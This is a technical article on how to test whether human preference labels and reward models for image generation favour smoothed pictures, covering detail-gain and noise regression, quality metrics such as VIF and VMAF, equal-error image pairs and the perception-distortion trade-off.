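# Testing whether preference data and reward models favour smoothed outputs

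## What smoothing bias is, and how lost detail differs from added noise

Smoothing bias is a preference for the smoother of two outputs beyond what differences in accuracy explain. Many AI developers ask people to choose between two outputs for the same input, then train a generative system to produce more of what people picked. If people tend to pick pictures with flattened skin and foliage, even when the other picture is at least as faithful to the subject, the system will learn to flatten them. Some raters and some automatic quality measures have the opposite bias, giving higher scores to crisp texture that the subject never had, so a fair test must be able to detect bias in either direction.

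The raw material of this kind of training is the preference pair, which consists of two outputs and a label recording which one a rater preferred. A collection of such pairs is a preference dataset. Training takes far more judgements than people can supply, so developers fit a reward model to the dataset: a model, usually a neural network, that takes one output and returns a number, its score. The Bradley–Terry rule connects scores to labels. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two outputs, then

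P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The probability of preferring A is a logistic function of the score difference. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2 gives 88%. Adding 10 to every score would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on the difference. Developers fit the model by adjusting it to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible.

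A preference label records which output a rater chose but not why, so a reward model trained only on labels can't distinguish a rater who chose A for its accuracy from one who chose it because they found grain ugly. Even a mild preference for smoothness can matter. If 60% of raters choose the smoother of two otherwise equivalent outputs, the best-fitting score difference is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. A generator trained to maximise the score can then raise it by about 0.41 on every picture by smoothing, even though 40% of raters preferred the less smooth output.

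### Three reasons to prefer the smoother picture

A photograph of a knitted jumper taken in dim light may be full of speckle. One restoration program removes the speckle along with most of the knit texture, while another keeps the texture but leaves some of the speckle. A rater who compares the two results might prefer the smoother one for any of three quite different reasons.

The smooth version may be more accurate. Suppose the photographer also took a long exposure from a tripod, with no visible speckle. That picture can serve as the reference, the true or original version used to measure an output's error. The leftover speckle in the second restoration may well add more error than the missing knit does in the first. This is common, since the estimate with the lowest expected squared error is itself smooth. A rater who prefers the smooth picture because it is more accurate is giving the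 developers what they want.

Or the rater may dislike noise. Speckle is visible and looks like a fault, so the rater may mark the picture down by more than the error warrants, even when the knit underneath is nearly perfect.

Or the rater may be unable to see what is missing. Someone who sees only the two outputs cannot know that the jumper was knitted, because a jumper could plausibly have a plain woollen surface.

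Only the dislike of noise and the failure to notice lost detail count as smoothing bias, and they need different remedies. Showing the reference next to the two outputs would expose a missing knit texture, but would do little about someone's dislike of grain. "Bias" here means a departure from accuracy, not bad taste. A person is entitled to prefer holiday snapshots without grain, but the same preference is more worrying in a medical scan, where the doctor may be looking for the fine structure.

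Separating the accuracy explanation from the other two requires a measure of error and a measure of smoothness that is not confounded by noise. Such a smoothness measure is harder to find than it seems.

### Detail gain and added variation

Begin by splitting the picture into coarse and fine structure. One simple way is to blur a copy and subtract it from the original; what remains is the fine detail, a field of small positive and negative values that average to zero. A wavelet transform does the same job more carefully and yields several bands, from coarse to fine. Within one band, let x be the reference's detail at a given point and let E be the variance of x across the band. Let y be the output's detail at the same point. Then write

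y = g·x + v

where v is a remainder uncorrelated with x, with mean zero and variance s². The number g is the detail gain, the share of the reference's fine detail that survives in the output. The remainder v is added variation: fine structure in the output that does not come from the reference.

The error follows in one step. The difference y − x equals v − (1 − g)x. Square it and take the average, and the cross term drops out because v and x are uncorrelated:

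error = (1 − g)²E + s²

This is the mean squared error within the band. The first term is the error from lost detail, and the second is the error from added variation. Wang and Bovik make the same point about a chain of distortions, whose overall squared error is the sum of the separate errors when the distortions are independent and zero-mean. In these terms, smoothing means that g is below 1 and s² is zero.

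Anyone who has both the reference and the output can estimate g and s² by ordinary linear regression. Plot the output's detail against the reference's detail, one dot per point in the picture. The slope of the best-fitting line is g and the scatter around the line is s²:

g = Cov(x, y) / Var(x)

s² = Var(y) − g·Cov(x, y)

Suppose E is 100 and a blur halves every fluctuation in the band. The covariance is then 50, so g is 0.5. The output's variance is 25, so s² is 25 − 0.5 × 50 = 0. The error is 0.25 × 100 = 25.

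Adding independent speckle with variance 25 instead, without changing the detail, leaves the covariance at 100 and g at 1. The output's variance rises to 125, so s² and the error are both 25. The speckled picture is therefore as far from the reference as the blurred one.

Invented detail is more troublesome. Suppose a restoration program keeps the knit at half strength, then adds a convincing but unrelated woollen texture until the surface looks as rich as the original. The real detail contributes a variance of 25 and the added texture contributes 75. Regression gives g = 0.5 and s² = 75. The error is 100, with 25 from the lost detail and 75 from the added texture. The picture looks much better than the blurred one but has four times its error.

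| Output | g | s² | Error | Output's own variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect copy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Blur | 0.5 | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| Speckle | 1 | 25 | 25 | 125 |
| Sharpening | 1.5 | 0 | 25 | 225 |
| Half real, half invented | 0.5 | 75 | 100 | 100 |
| Flat surface | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Wholly invented | 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |

If a program has lost the knit entirely, inventing a new one produces twice the squared error of leaving the surface flat. As the table shows, g can also exceed 1, which happens when sharpening exaggerates real detail. A gain of 1.5 produces the same squared error as a gain of 0.5.

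The arithmetic always works, because least squares makes the remainder uncorrelated with the reference, but g and s² reflect lost detail and added noise only if they are measured carefully. Suppose a program keeps all the detail in one half of a picture and removes it from the other half. A single regression over the whole picture gives g = 0.5 and s² = 25, although nobody added any noise. Fitting g in small windows fixes this but makes each estimate less precise. With s² as large as E, a window of 18 by 18 independent values gives g with a standard error of about 0.06. Testers also need to align the two images first, because if an output is shifted sideways by a pixel, its finest detail no longer lines up with the reference, so g falls and s² rises even though a viewer notices nothing.

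Regression also puts random speckle and invented texture into the same remainder. This is correct for measuring accuracy, since neither belongs to the subject. But raters may treat the two very differently, because speckle looks like a fault while an invented knit texture looks real. Raters' preference for a blurred picture over a speckled one therefore doesn't show how they would judge invented detail.

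### Measures that need no reference

Testers often have no reference to compare an output with, as when a picture is generated from a written prompt. They then use measures that they can compute from the output alone, but none of the usual ones can distinguish noise from detail.

The most direct measure is high-frequency energy, the variance of the output's own fine structure. In the notation above it equals g²E + s², so a single number depends on three unknowns. The last column of the table shows that the perfect copy, the half-invented picture and the wholly invented one all have a variance of 100, although their errors are 0, 100 and 200. A tester who sorted these pictures by high-frequency energy would call them equally detailed.

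The variance of the Laplacian, a common focus check, has the same weakness more severely. A simple Laplacian filter multiplies each pixel by four and subtracts its four neighbours, so the result is near zero on a smooth surface and large at edges and in texture. It is also large in noise, because the filter multiplies the variance of independent pixel noise by 20 (sixteen from the central pixel and one from each neighbour). A little grain can therefore raise the measured variance more than a good deal of real but gentle texture does.

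JPEG file size, which some published tests of reward models have used, is a less direct measure of smoothness. A JPEG encoder cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, describes each block as a mixture of wave patterns and rounds the weak patterns to zero. Smooth blocks leave mostly zeros and take up few bytes. Speckle takes up many bytes, and so does a field of grass, whether the grass was in the real scene or was invented.

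These measures are still a decent way to check that a blur did what the tester intended. If a tester blurs one picture by known amounts, high-frequency energy falls steadily with g, because nothing else changes. When comparing outputs from different systems, however, a small file or a low Laplacian variance doesn't necessarily mean lost detail, because the picture may only have less noise or a plainer subject.

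More elaborate methods have the same problem. *Partial-Reference IQA Based on Hermite-Gauss Structural Prediction and Texture Deviation* (Giannitrapani, Di Claudio and Jacovitti, 2026) presents a quality measure designed to take as little as possible from the reference. It needs only one number per pair of images, a noise estimate computed by comparing the brightness gradients of the reference and the distorted picture around strong edges. The rest of the analysis, including the prediction of edge structure, uses the distorted picture alone. One design doesn't prove that noise estimation always needs a reference, but this one suggests that noise is hard to estimate without it.

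A trained network can do better than file size because it can learn what real textures look like. In *TRIG*, Xu, Cui and colleagues (2026) start from a network trained to tell photographed textures from synthetic ones. They train an additional part of it to spot regions of real photographs that they have deliberately damaged with blur, changes to the frequency spectrum or noise. Their aim is realism, which they distinguish from sharpness because real photographs contain out-of-focus backgrounds and sensor noise. They count noise that grows with the brightness of the scene as natural, since real sensor noise behaves this way. Noise of constant strength counts as damage, and they use it to model the false fine detail that some generators add to make images look sharper.

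Such a network can judge whether a texture is plausible, but no amount of training on textures will enable it to tell whether this particular jumper had this particular knit. An invented texture that matched real wool in every statistic would get a perfect realism score with a detail gain of zero.

### Quality measures that separate loss from addition

Several image-quality measures that long predate reward models split an output in much the way described above. The best known is Visual Information Fidelity (VIF). In *Image Information and Visual Quality*, Sheikh and Bovik model the distorted image, band by band, as the reference multiplied by a local gain, plus white noise. The gain represents blur, and the noise represents everything additive. They estimate both with the regression given earlier, in a sliding window of 18 by 18 values. To check the model, they used the estimated gain and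 noise to synthesise new distorted images. They judged these about as annoying as the real ones for blur, white noise and moderate compression. The match was poor for heavy JPEG compression, whose blocky artefacts resemble neither blur nor noise. A model with noise alone did much worse.

VIF then converts gain and noise into one score. Sheikh and Bovik treat the eye as a channel that adds some noise of its own, with variance N, and ask how much information about the reference gets through. For a simplified picture in which each band has a single variance, the score is

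VIF = Σ log₂(1 + g²E / (s² + N)) ÷ Σ log₂(1 + E / N)

with the sums running over bands. A perfect copy scores 1 and a picture with no trace of the reference scores 0. A noiseless boost in contrast scores above 1, and Sheikh and Bovik present this as a virtue, because people often find such pictures better than the original.

They tested the score on 779 distorted images made from 29 originals, with 20 to 25 observers rating each image. VIF correlated with the ratings at 0.95, compared with 0.83 for the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which is squared error on a logarithmic scale. Squared error did poorly almost entirely on images without added noise. When only white noise varied, both measures predicted the ratings to within about 2.5 points on a 100-point scale. When only blur varied, squared error typically missed by 9.8 points and VIF by 3.4. Different people rated each type of distortion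 in separate experiments, so no one chose directly between a blurred picture and a noisy one.

The VIF score depends on how heavily it weighs blur against noise. With N at 10, the blurred picture from the table scores 0.52 and the speckled one 0.56. With N at 1, the order reverses, and they score 0.71 and 0.34. The two pictures have the same squared error, and their ranking depends on N, a constant that Sheikh and Bovik tuned by hand to fit their observers' ratings. Giannitrapani, Di Claudio and Jacovitti (2025), in *BELE*, note that VIF handles extra noise much like the energy that blur removes, since both count as lost information. The score also ignores the harm in invented detail. A flat surface and a wholly invented knit both have a gain of zero, so both score 0. VIF is therefore a poor measure for testing smoothing bias, and a tester needs its gain and noise estimates reported separately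 instead.

Some implementations of VIF smooth the image with a Gaussian filter before measuring it. In *Towards properties of adversarial image perturbations* (2025), an image recovered by maximising VIF had high-frequency noise, and the suggested cause is that the filter removed this noise before the measurement. Anyone testing the finest frequency band should check that the software does not filter it out first.

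Other measures keep lost and added detail separate for longer. *Image quality assessment based on a degradation model* describes one measure for additive noise and another for frequency distortion, which is how far the gain departs from 1 across frequencies. Di Claudio and Jacovitti (2017), in *A Detail Based Method for Linear Full Reference Image Quality Prediction*, apply least squares to brightness gradients in windows a few pixels wide. They use three coefficients at each point instead of the simple model's one, so that they can capture blur that is stronger in one direction than another. As the formula predicts, their maps show weakened gradients nearly everywhere and almost no residual for a blurred image, and random residuals for a noisy one. Compressed images have both weakened gradients and residuals, mostly in different places. They also found that missing detail affects ratings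 roughly in proportion to the loss, while spurious detail affects them roughly with the logarithm of the signal-to-residual ratio. If that holds generally, the rate at which viewers trade noise for blur depends on how much of each the picture already has.

The detail-loss and additive-impairment measure that Songnan Li and colleagues published in 2011 makes the split separately for each wavelet coefficient. *One Transform To Compute Them All* (2023) writes the model as gain times reference plus additive impairment, the same form as before. Zhi Li's Netflix memo, *On VMAF’s property in the presence of image enhancement operations* (2020), sets out the full calculation. The measure divides the output's coefficient by the reference's, limits the ratio to the range from 0 to 1, and multiplies the reference's coefficient by the result to get the "restored" part. The rest of the output's coefficient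 is the additive impairment. If the reference has 10 and the output has 5, the restored part is 5 and the impairment is 0, which is pure loss. If the output has 14, the restored part is 10 and the impairment is 4.

Working one coefficient at a time mistakes noise for smoothing wherever the noise opposes the detail. Random noise of size 3, for example, can change a coefficient of 10 to 13 or 7. The method correctly classifies the change to 13 as an impairment of 3, but it classifies the change to 7 as a loss of 3 with no impairment. Regression over a window is the better tool for testing smoothing bias because it avoids most of this error. The positive and negative noise cancel in the slope and show up in the scatter instead.

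Netflix built VMAF, a widely used score for video quality, by feeding several simpler measures into a regression trained on viewers' ratings. Four of the inputs come from VIF, and another is the detail-loss half of the 2011 measure. Li points out that Netflix left out the other half, which measures additive impairments. The formula in *VMAF Re-implementation on PyTorch* (2023) confirms this, with the restored coefficients in the numerator, the original ones in the denominator, and no separate term for the impairment.

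The omission affected how VMAF scores enhanced video. The detail-loss measure includes a special rule for contrast enhancement, which lets the restored part exceed the original when an output seems to have amplified real detail. When Li sharpened one frame of a standard test video and compared it with the untouched frame, VMAF rose from 97 to 112 (with the usual ceiling of 100 switched off). Equalising the frame's histogram, which also raises contrast, took the score to 144. In the sharpened frame, all four VIF inputs fell below 1 and only the detail-loss input went up. Li accepts that moderate enhancement can please viewers, but reports that VMAF overrates excessive enhancement. Disallowing gains above 1 lowered the sharpened frame's score to 85.

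At low bitrates, a streaming service can send a small picture and enlarge it, which loses detail, or send a large picture and compress it hard, which adds blocks and other artefacts. *VMAF v1* (Bampis, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the older VMAF tended to score the large, heavily compressed picture higher, even where its artefacts could annoy viewers. It attributes this partly to the detail-loss input, which penalises missing detail but may respond too weakly to added artefacts. The new version, which Netflix released in June 2026, brings back the additive-impairment half and combines it linearly with the detail-loss half.

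## Building pairs with equal error and different noise

An equal-error pair is two versions of one picture that are equally far from the reference, one because it has lost detail and the other because it has gained noise. Since both are equally accurate, accuracy can't explain why a rater keeps choosing the same kind. Mean squared error is the natural measure to start with, because its arithmetic is simple enough for a tester to hit a target error exactly.

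### Making a pair from a clean reference

The procedure needs a clean reference, a blur filter and a source of random numbers.

1. Choose the error that both versions should have, and call it D.
2. Blur a copy of the reference, measure its error, and adjust the blur until the error is D.
3. Draw random values with mean zero, independent of the picture. Scale them until their mean square is D, and add them to an untouched copy.
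4. Save both versions, reopen the files, measure both errors again, and estimate g and s² for each by regression.

The blurred and speckled outputs in the earlier table form such a pair. In a band with energy E = 100, halving the detail gives an error of 25, and so does adding noise with a standard deviation of 5. The fine-detail energy is 25 in the blurred version and 125 in the speckled one. For any other target error D, the gain for the blur is 1 − √(D/E) and the standard deviation of the noise is √D.

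Blurring a band can raise the error only to E, the value reached when the band is completely flat, while noise can raise it without limit. If the picture is plain and the tester wants a large error, they therefore have to blur coarser structure too or pick a reference with more texture.

The final check is needed because saving a file can make the two errors unequal. Pixel values usually run from 0 to 255, so noise that would push a pixel outside that range is cut off, which leaves the noisy version with less error than planned. JPEG would remove some of the noise and add artefacts, so the files should be saved in a lossless format. The regression should also show almost no remainder for the blurred version and a gain near 1 for the noisy one.

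In *Image database TID2013*, Ponomarenko, Jin and colleagues (2015) automated the adjustment for a dataset of 3,000 deliberately damaged pictures. They started from one setting that gave too much error and one that gave too little, tried a setting in between, and kept narrowing the interval until the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) was close enough to the target. The tolerance was 0.025 decibels for some kinds of damage and 0.1 or 0.2 decibels for more complex kinds. A gap of 0.025 decibels is a difference of about 0.6% in squared error, and a gap of 0.2 decibels is about 5%.

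Two images with equal total error can differ in where the error falls. Blur concentrates it in fine bands and textured areas, while white noise spreads it evenly. *Mean Squared Error* (Wang and Bovik, 2009) shows a portrait with uniform noise that looks severe on the face and is almost invisible in textured areas. *TID2008* (Ponomarenko, Lukin and colleagues), the paper on an earlier dataset, gives a similar example with noise from coarsely rounded pixel values. At about 24 decibels, the noise was hard to notice in a heavily textured picture and obvious in a plainer one.

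A tester can correct for this by giving the noise in each band and region the same variance as the blur's error there, (1 − g)²E. With an orthogonal wavelet transform, the band errors add up to the pixel error, so the blurred and noisy versions still have equal total error. But noise shaped this way is also harder to see. It suits a test of whether raters value real detail, while a test of how they react to camera grain should use noise that resembles camera grain.

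The error also has to be large enough to see. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a mean squared error of 25 is a PSNR of about 34 decibels. Ponomarenko and colleagues added a 33-decibel level to their dataset because critics wanted nearly invisible damage. Raters might therefore split evenly on the worked example because they can't tell the versions apart, so a real test should include larger errors.

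### Pairs from a restoration program

Speckle on a clean photograph is a crude fault, and modern restoration programs are more likely to add false but plausible texture than to leave speckle. A tester can match errors for false texture too.

Suppose a program receives a damaged picture. Many originals could have produced it, some more probable than others. Let m be their probability-weighted average and V their mean squared distance from m. The true original is one of these candidates, and the program doesn't know which. For any output c that it produces from the damaged picture alone,

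expected error of c = V + (mean squared distance from c to m)

The cross term vanishes because the candidates are centred on m. Freirich, Michaeli and Meir (2021), in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*, build their results on this decomposition, and it gives the error of several useful outputs directly:

- The average m is at distance zero from itself, so its error is V. Nothing can do better.
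- One plausible original drawn at random lies, on average, V away from m, so its error is 2V.
- A blend that starts at m and goes a fraction a of the way to the random draw lies a²V away, so its error is V(1 + a²). Going halfway costs only 25% more error than the average.
- A blurred copy of m, blurred until it has moved by V, has an error of 2V and so matches the random draw.

For example, in a band with E = 100 and V = 20, the average has a variance of E − V = 80. Halving its detail moves it by 0.5² × 80 = 20, which equals V.

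| Output | g | s² | Error | Output's own variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of plausible originals | 0.8 | 16 | 20 | 80 |
| Halfway blend | 0.8 | 21 | 25 | 85 |
| Random draw | 0.8 | 36 | 40 | 100 |
| Average with its detail halved | 0.4 | 4 | 40 | 20 |

The random draw has no more real detail than the average. Both have a gain of 0.8 because both already use all the information the damaged picture contains about the original. The draw has as much texture as a real photograph, but the texture it adds to the average is invented. A rater who compares the draw with the blurred average chooses between invented texture and lost detail at equal error. This is closer to the choice that current image generators present than a comparison of blur with speckle would be.

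Blur within the band can match the random draw only if V is at most half of E, because flattening the average completely moves it by E − V. When the input has lost more than that, the tester can instead use a blend with a smaller weight on the random part. The formulas describe averages over all plausible originals, so the draw may by chance be a little closer to or further from one particular reference. The tester should therefore measure both outputs against the true reference and adjust the blur.

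Diffusion models, which build pictures by removing noise step by step, make this construction practical because many of them can restore the same input repeatedly with different results. Averaging K independent draws gives an error of V(1 + 1/K), where V is the minimum, so 16 draws come within about 6% of it. *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms* (2025) found that individual draws kept high-frequency structure and that the average of all draws was much smoother, as the theory predicts. The benchmark also tests whether a sampler's uncertainty is accurate, by checking whether regions meant to contain the true signal with a given probability contain it that often. A sampler whose draws vary too little will fail that check, and its single draws won't have twice the error of its average.

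### The perception–distortion trade-off

The choice between the average and the random draw is an instance of a general result from *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff* (Blau and Michaeli, 2017), which separates two properties of a restoration program. Distortion is the average distance between the program's outputs and the originals. Perceptual quality is how closely the outputs resemble real pictures as a population, whether or not each output resembles its original. A program that ignored its input and returned random real photographs would have perfect perceptual quality but high distortion.

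They proved that lowering the permitted distortion never improves the best attainable perceptual quality. Near the limit, a program can improve one only by worsening the other. For squared error, they also proved that perfect realism never requires more than twice the minimum error, which lowers PSNR by 3 decibels. The random draw achieves perfect realism with exactly twice the minimum error.

Real programs behaved much as the proof suggests. Blau and Michaeli plotted 16 programs that enlarge pictures fourfold, and none combined very low error with very high realism. The most realistic ones had nearly √2 times the lowest root-mean-square error, or nearly twice the squared error. Blau and Michaeli scored realism with an automatic measure, but they report that it had agreed well with human ratings in an earlier contest between such programs.

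A perfectly realistic output needs at most twice the minimum error, and Freirich and colleagues show that it can often be more accurate than the random draw. If the values in the band above follow a joint bell-shaped distribution with the input, amplifying the average by about 12% restores its variance to 100 with an error of 21.1. For other distributions with the same variances, the lowest error of a perfectly realistic output is between 21.1 and 40. They also found that blending the average with the most accurate of the perfectly realistic outputs gives the lowest possible error at every intermediate level of realism, as they measure it.

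Random draws still have an advantage. *Reasons for the Superiority of Stochastic Estimators over Deterministic Ones* (2022) considers damage with no randomness, such as shrinking a picture by a fixed rule. In that case, drawing at random from the plausible originals is the only method that is both perfectly realistic and perfectly consistent with the input, meaning that damaging the output again would reproduce the input. A realistic picture with less squared error may be inconsistent with the input.

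A plain comparison between the average and a random draw is weak evidence of smoothing bias. The average is smoother and has half the error, so a rater who prefers it may be preferring accuracy. Comparing the blurred average with the draw removes that explanation, because the blurred average is smoother than the draw but no more accurate. It is useful only as a probe, since a developer would rather ship the unblurred average, which is more accurate and has more detail.

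Compressed images have the same problem, with file size as a third quantity. *An Overview of Rate-Distortion-Perception Theory* (2026) describes how Blau and Michaeli added a realism constraint to the classic problem of minimising distortion for a given number of bits. Anyone who builds pairs from compressed images should therefore hold the bit rate constant or report it.

### Equal-error images and maximum differentiation

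The idea of comparing outputs that have equal error is older than reward models. Wang and Bovik distorted a photograph of Einstein in six ways, including a contrast stretch, a brightness shift, noise, compression and blur, and gave every version a mean squared error between 306 and 313. The brightness shift left the picture looking almost untouched, while the noise and blur were obvious. Wang and Bovik describe all images with the same mean squared error as lying on a sphere around the reference image. The error fixes an image's distance from the reference but not its direction, and the direction greatly affects how good the image looks to viewers.

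They chose those examples by hand. *Maximum differentiation (MAD) competition* (Wang and Simoncelli, 2008) describes how a computer can find the most revealing images. Its toy example compares two theories of how people perceive the contrast between a grey square and its background. In the first theory, contrast depends on the difference in brightness, and in the second, on that difference divided by the background's brightness. A square of brightness 40 on a background of 20 and a square of 220 on a background of 200 have equal contrast under the first theory and very unequal contrast under the second. If viewers see a clear difference in contrast between the two, the first theory is wrong.

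For pictures, Wang and Simoncelli tested mean squared error against the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares brightness, contrast and correlation in small windows and scores a perfect copy 1. Their algorithm starts from a noisy copy of the reference picture and repeatedly adjusts the pixels to raise SSIM. At each step, it removes any part of the adjustment that would change the squared error, then corrects the small drift that remains. Another run lowers SSIM in the same way. Together, the runs produce the best and worst pictures by SSIM that the algorithm can find at one squared error. The algorithm then holds SSIM fixed while it minimises and maximises squared error.

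Ten references at ten noise levels gave 200 pairs. Five people, one of them an author, saw each pair twice alongside the original and chose the better picture. At low noise levels they did no better than chance on any of the pairs. At higher levels all five could see which picture was better when the two had equal squared error, but they disagreed when the two had equal SSIM. Squared error therefore failed to capture a difference that matters to viewers. Five viewers are few, but their agreement makes this result hard to dismiss.

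An equal-error pair also holds error fixed, but the tester varies detail gain and noise instead of SSIM, and doesn't push them to extremes. This avoids one drawback Wang and Simoncelli list, that the computer's pictures can look highly unnatural. Their warning that the method can show a measure is wrong but can't prove one right still applies. Their search may also get stuck before it finds the most revealing pair, so a failed search could be the reason viewers see no difference.

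The technique is standard enough to have open software, documented in plenoptic's *MAD Competition Usage*. Researchers have also used it to show how much pictures with the same squared error can differ. *Learning a distance measure from the information-estimation geometry of data* (2025) reports competitions at five levels from 30 down to 10 decibels, a hundredfold range of squared error. Even at large errors, the pictures that scored best on the paper's new measure kept the overall geometry of the reference.

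### Finding matched pairs in existing data

A tester can also look for equal-error pairs among existing pictures. *Quantifying Visual Image Quality* (2021) describes an exhaustive computer search of a large pool as an alternative to synthesis. *Active Fine-Tuning from gMAD Examples Improves Blind Image Quality Assessment* (2020) explains that selection needs only scores, while synthesis takes a lot of computation and works badly with measures that have no usable gradient. *When No-Reference Image Quality Models Meet MAP Estimation in Diffusion Latents* (2024) notes that selection has spread to other tasks, including comparing large language models.

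Researchers can find pairs for a smoothing test by computing each output's error and detail gain, then selecting outputs of the same reference with nearly equal errors and very different gains. TID2013 is a convenient source. It contains 25 references, each with Gaussian noise and Gaussian blur at about 33, 30, 27, 24 and 21 decibels, which makes 125 near-matched pairs with human scores. The scores are based on 524,340 individual judgements.

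Those scores don't quite measure preference, because raters saw the reference and had to choose the picture that differed less from it. As in a chess tournament, raters compared each picture with nine others per session and, after the early rounds, mostly with ones that had similar records. They may therefore have compared the noisy and blurred members of a pair with each other only occasionally, and the scores of both mostly reflect comparisons with other pictures. Raters compared only versions of the same reference, so the original scores are also hard to compare across references. *Cross-content quality scaling of TID2013 image quality dataset* provides rescaled scores that are more consistent.

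The earlier TID2008 data contain a hint of a preference against smoothing. In *Color Image Database TID2013*, Ponomarenko, Ieremeiev and colleagues report that raters often judged a denoised picture no better than the noisy one, even when its PSNR was a few decibels higher. In their printed example, the denoised picture has a PSNR of 28.19 decibels and the noisy one 26.99, so denoising removed about 24% of the squared error, yet they think the denoised picture looks worse. They attribute this to filter artefacts as well as leftover noise, so lost detail may not be the whole reason. The kind of noise also matters, since at equal PSNR, blotchy noise that spreads across neighbouring pixels was among the most annoying faults in the dataset.

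The errors in each pair must match closely, because a small difference in accuracy can look like a preference for smoothness. Suppose a rater cares only about accuracy and picks the more accurate of two outputs 60% of the time when their errors differ by 1 decibel. A tester accepts pairs whose errors differ by up to 1 decibel. If the smoother output is more accurate by half a decibel on average, this rater will choose it about 55% of the time, despite having no bias towards smoothness. Restoration data is likely to have this imbalance, because outputs near the average of plausible originals are both smoother and more accurate.

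Cutting the tolerance to 0.1 decibels would shrink the false preference to about half a percentage point, but might leave only 100 of 1,000 pairs. The standard error of the win rate would then rise from about 1.6 percentage points to 5, and the test could easily miss a real preference of 55%. It is better to choose pairs so that the smoother output is less accurate as often as it is more accurate, and by similar amounts. The tester can also model the win rate as a function of the error gap and estimate it at a gap of zero.

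Some published tolerances would be far too loose for this purpose. *Consolidated Dataset and Metrics for High-Dynamic-Range Image Quality* (2020) selected pairs whose scores differed greatly on one quality metric but by less than 1 JOD on another. At a difference of 1 JOD, 75% of observers choose the better picture, so a "similar" pair could still have a fairly clear winner. The paper also chose the 100 pairs with the largest disagreement between metrics, which is a good way to expose a metric's failures but would exaggerate a typical rater's smoothing bias.

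### When another measure disagrees

The main objection to matching pictures by squared error is that two pictures with equal squared error are usually unequal by some other measure. In Wang and Bovik's portrait example, the noisy version has a mean squared error of 309 and the blurred one 308. SSIM scores the blurred version higher, 0.641 against 0.576, but CW-SSIM, a variant that tolerates small shifts and rotations, scores the noisy version higher, 0.814 against 0.603. Whether a preference for the blurred portrait counts as a smoothing bias or as good judgement therefore depends on the measure used.

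Even the worked example isn't safe. Both of its versions keep the local brightness, so SSIM in a window reduces to

(2gE + C) / (E + g²E + s² + C)

where C is a small constant, about 58.5 for ordinary pictures. If the whole picture has the same texture, with a variance of 100, the blurred version scores 0.86 and the noisy one 0.91. Now suppose that half of the picture is flat and the other half has texture with a variance of 200. Halving the texture, or adding noise of variance 25 everywhere, still gives a mean squared error of 25. But the blurred version now scores 0.92 and the noisy one 0.82, because SSIM punishes noise heavily in flat areas.

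Using a more sophisticated measure doesn't solve the problem. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Linear Prediction as a Perceptual Metric* (2023) compared its own measure with LPIPS, which compares a neural network's internal responses to two pictures, and found that the two failed in different ways. Blau and Michaeli's proof covers every distortion measure, and their plots had the same empty corner when they replaced squared error with VIF or a neural-network distance, although the trade-off was milder for measures that capture an image's meaning. The most accurate output also doesn't always look blurry. When Blau and Michaeli removed noise from images of handwritten digits and counted only an exact match as correct, the best strategy returned more blank images as the noise increased.

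The best reply is to repeat the test with pairs matched under several measures and report whether the preference stays in the same direction. The tester can build a separate set for each measure, or match one set on several measures at once by controlling more features of the noise. In the half-flat picture, noise with a variance of 45.5 in the textured half and 4.5 in the flat half matches the blur in both squared error and SSIM. At least one measure should reflect what the outputs are used for. For medical scans, it might be the error in a tumour's measured width, and for speech, the share of words that listeners mishear.

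If raters prefer the smoother version in every set, the choice of measure is unlikely to be responsible. If the direction changes between sets, the results still show how raters' treatment of noise compares with each measure's. For example, if the smoother version wins 60% of comparisons when the tester matches squared error and 45% when the tester matches SSIM, raters penalise noise more than squared error does and less than SSIM does. Whether to call that a bias depends on which measure suits the task, and holiday snapshots may have no task on which to base that choice.

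Adding more measures can't answer the objection completely, because anyone can define an error that counts added noise and ignores lost detail. The blurred version of every pair would then have no error. Measures fitted to human ratings, such as Netflix's VMAF, can also incorporate the bias that the test is meant to find. A measure that predicted preferences perfectly would give equal scores only to pictures that raters like equally, so pairs matched on it would split 50–50 however strongly those raters favoured smoothness.

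## Comparing removal of detail with addition of noise

An equal-error pair tests a preference at one level of error, and the result can depend on the error measure. The two-series test covers a range of levels and compares every damaged copy with the original, which has zero error by any measure. The tester makes two series of copies from one clean reference, one with increasing loss of detail and the other with increasing noise. Raters see each copy beside the original, both unlabelled, and choose the one they prefer. The tester then plots the copy's win rate against its error, with a separate curve for each series. For a reward model, the tester replaces the win rate with the copy's score minus the original's.

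Two series alone could miss a liking for false sharpness, because a rater who enjoys crisp texture may still dislike speckle. The tester therefore adds a third series with invented detail. One way to make it is to replace part of the reference's fine detail with unrelated detail of the same kind, such as the knit of another jumper, while keeping the total amount of fine structure constant. In the earlier notation, a copy with detail gain g then needs added variation s² = (1 − g²)E, and its error is

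(1 − g)²E + (1 − g²)E = 2(1 − g)E

For a target error D, the gain is therefore 1 − D/(2E). With E = 100 and D = 50, the gain is 0.75 and the copy's invented detail has a variance of about 44.

The tester can also add invented texture to the untouched original. That copy has the same g and s² as a noisy copy with equal error, so any difference between their win rates comes from how the added texture or noise looks. With either method, the new texture has to follow the folds and lighting of the surface, or raters will react to the mismatch. One way to avoid this problem is to use random draws from a restoration program, as in the previous section.

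### Reading the curves

The table gives made-up win rates against the original, for a band with E = 100.

| Error | Lost detail | Added noise | Invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| 25 | 48% | 40% | 50% |
| 50 | 40% | 30% | 49% |
| 100 | 30% | 18% | 47% |

These raters never prefer a blurred copy to the original, but they still have a smoothing bias relative to squared error, because they tolerate more error when it comes from lost detail. If the two columns were swapped, the bias would be reversed. The invented-detail curve hardly changes, perhaps because raters see two equally detailed jumpers and can't tell which knit is real. If it rose above 50%, that would show a preference for false detail.

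To find the noise level that lowers the win rate as much as a given blur, the tester picks a win rate and reads off the error at which each curve reaches it. At a 30% win rate, the blur has an error of 100 and the noise an error of 50. The exchange rate at that point is therefore 50, which is the extra error that raters accept in return for smoothness. It can vary along the curves, so the tester should report it at several win rates.

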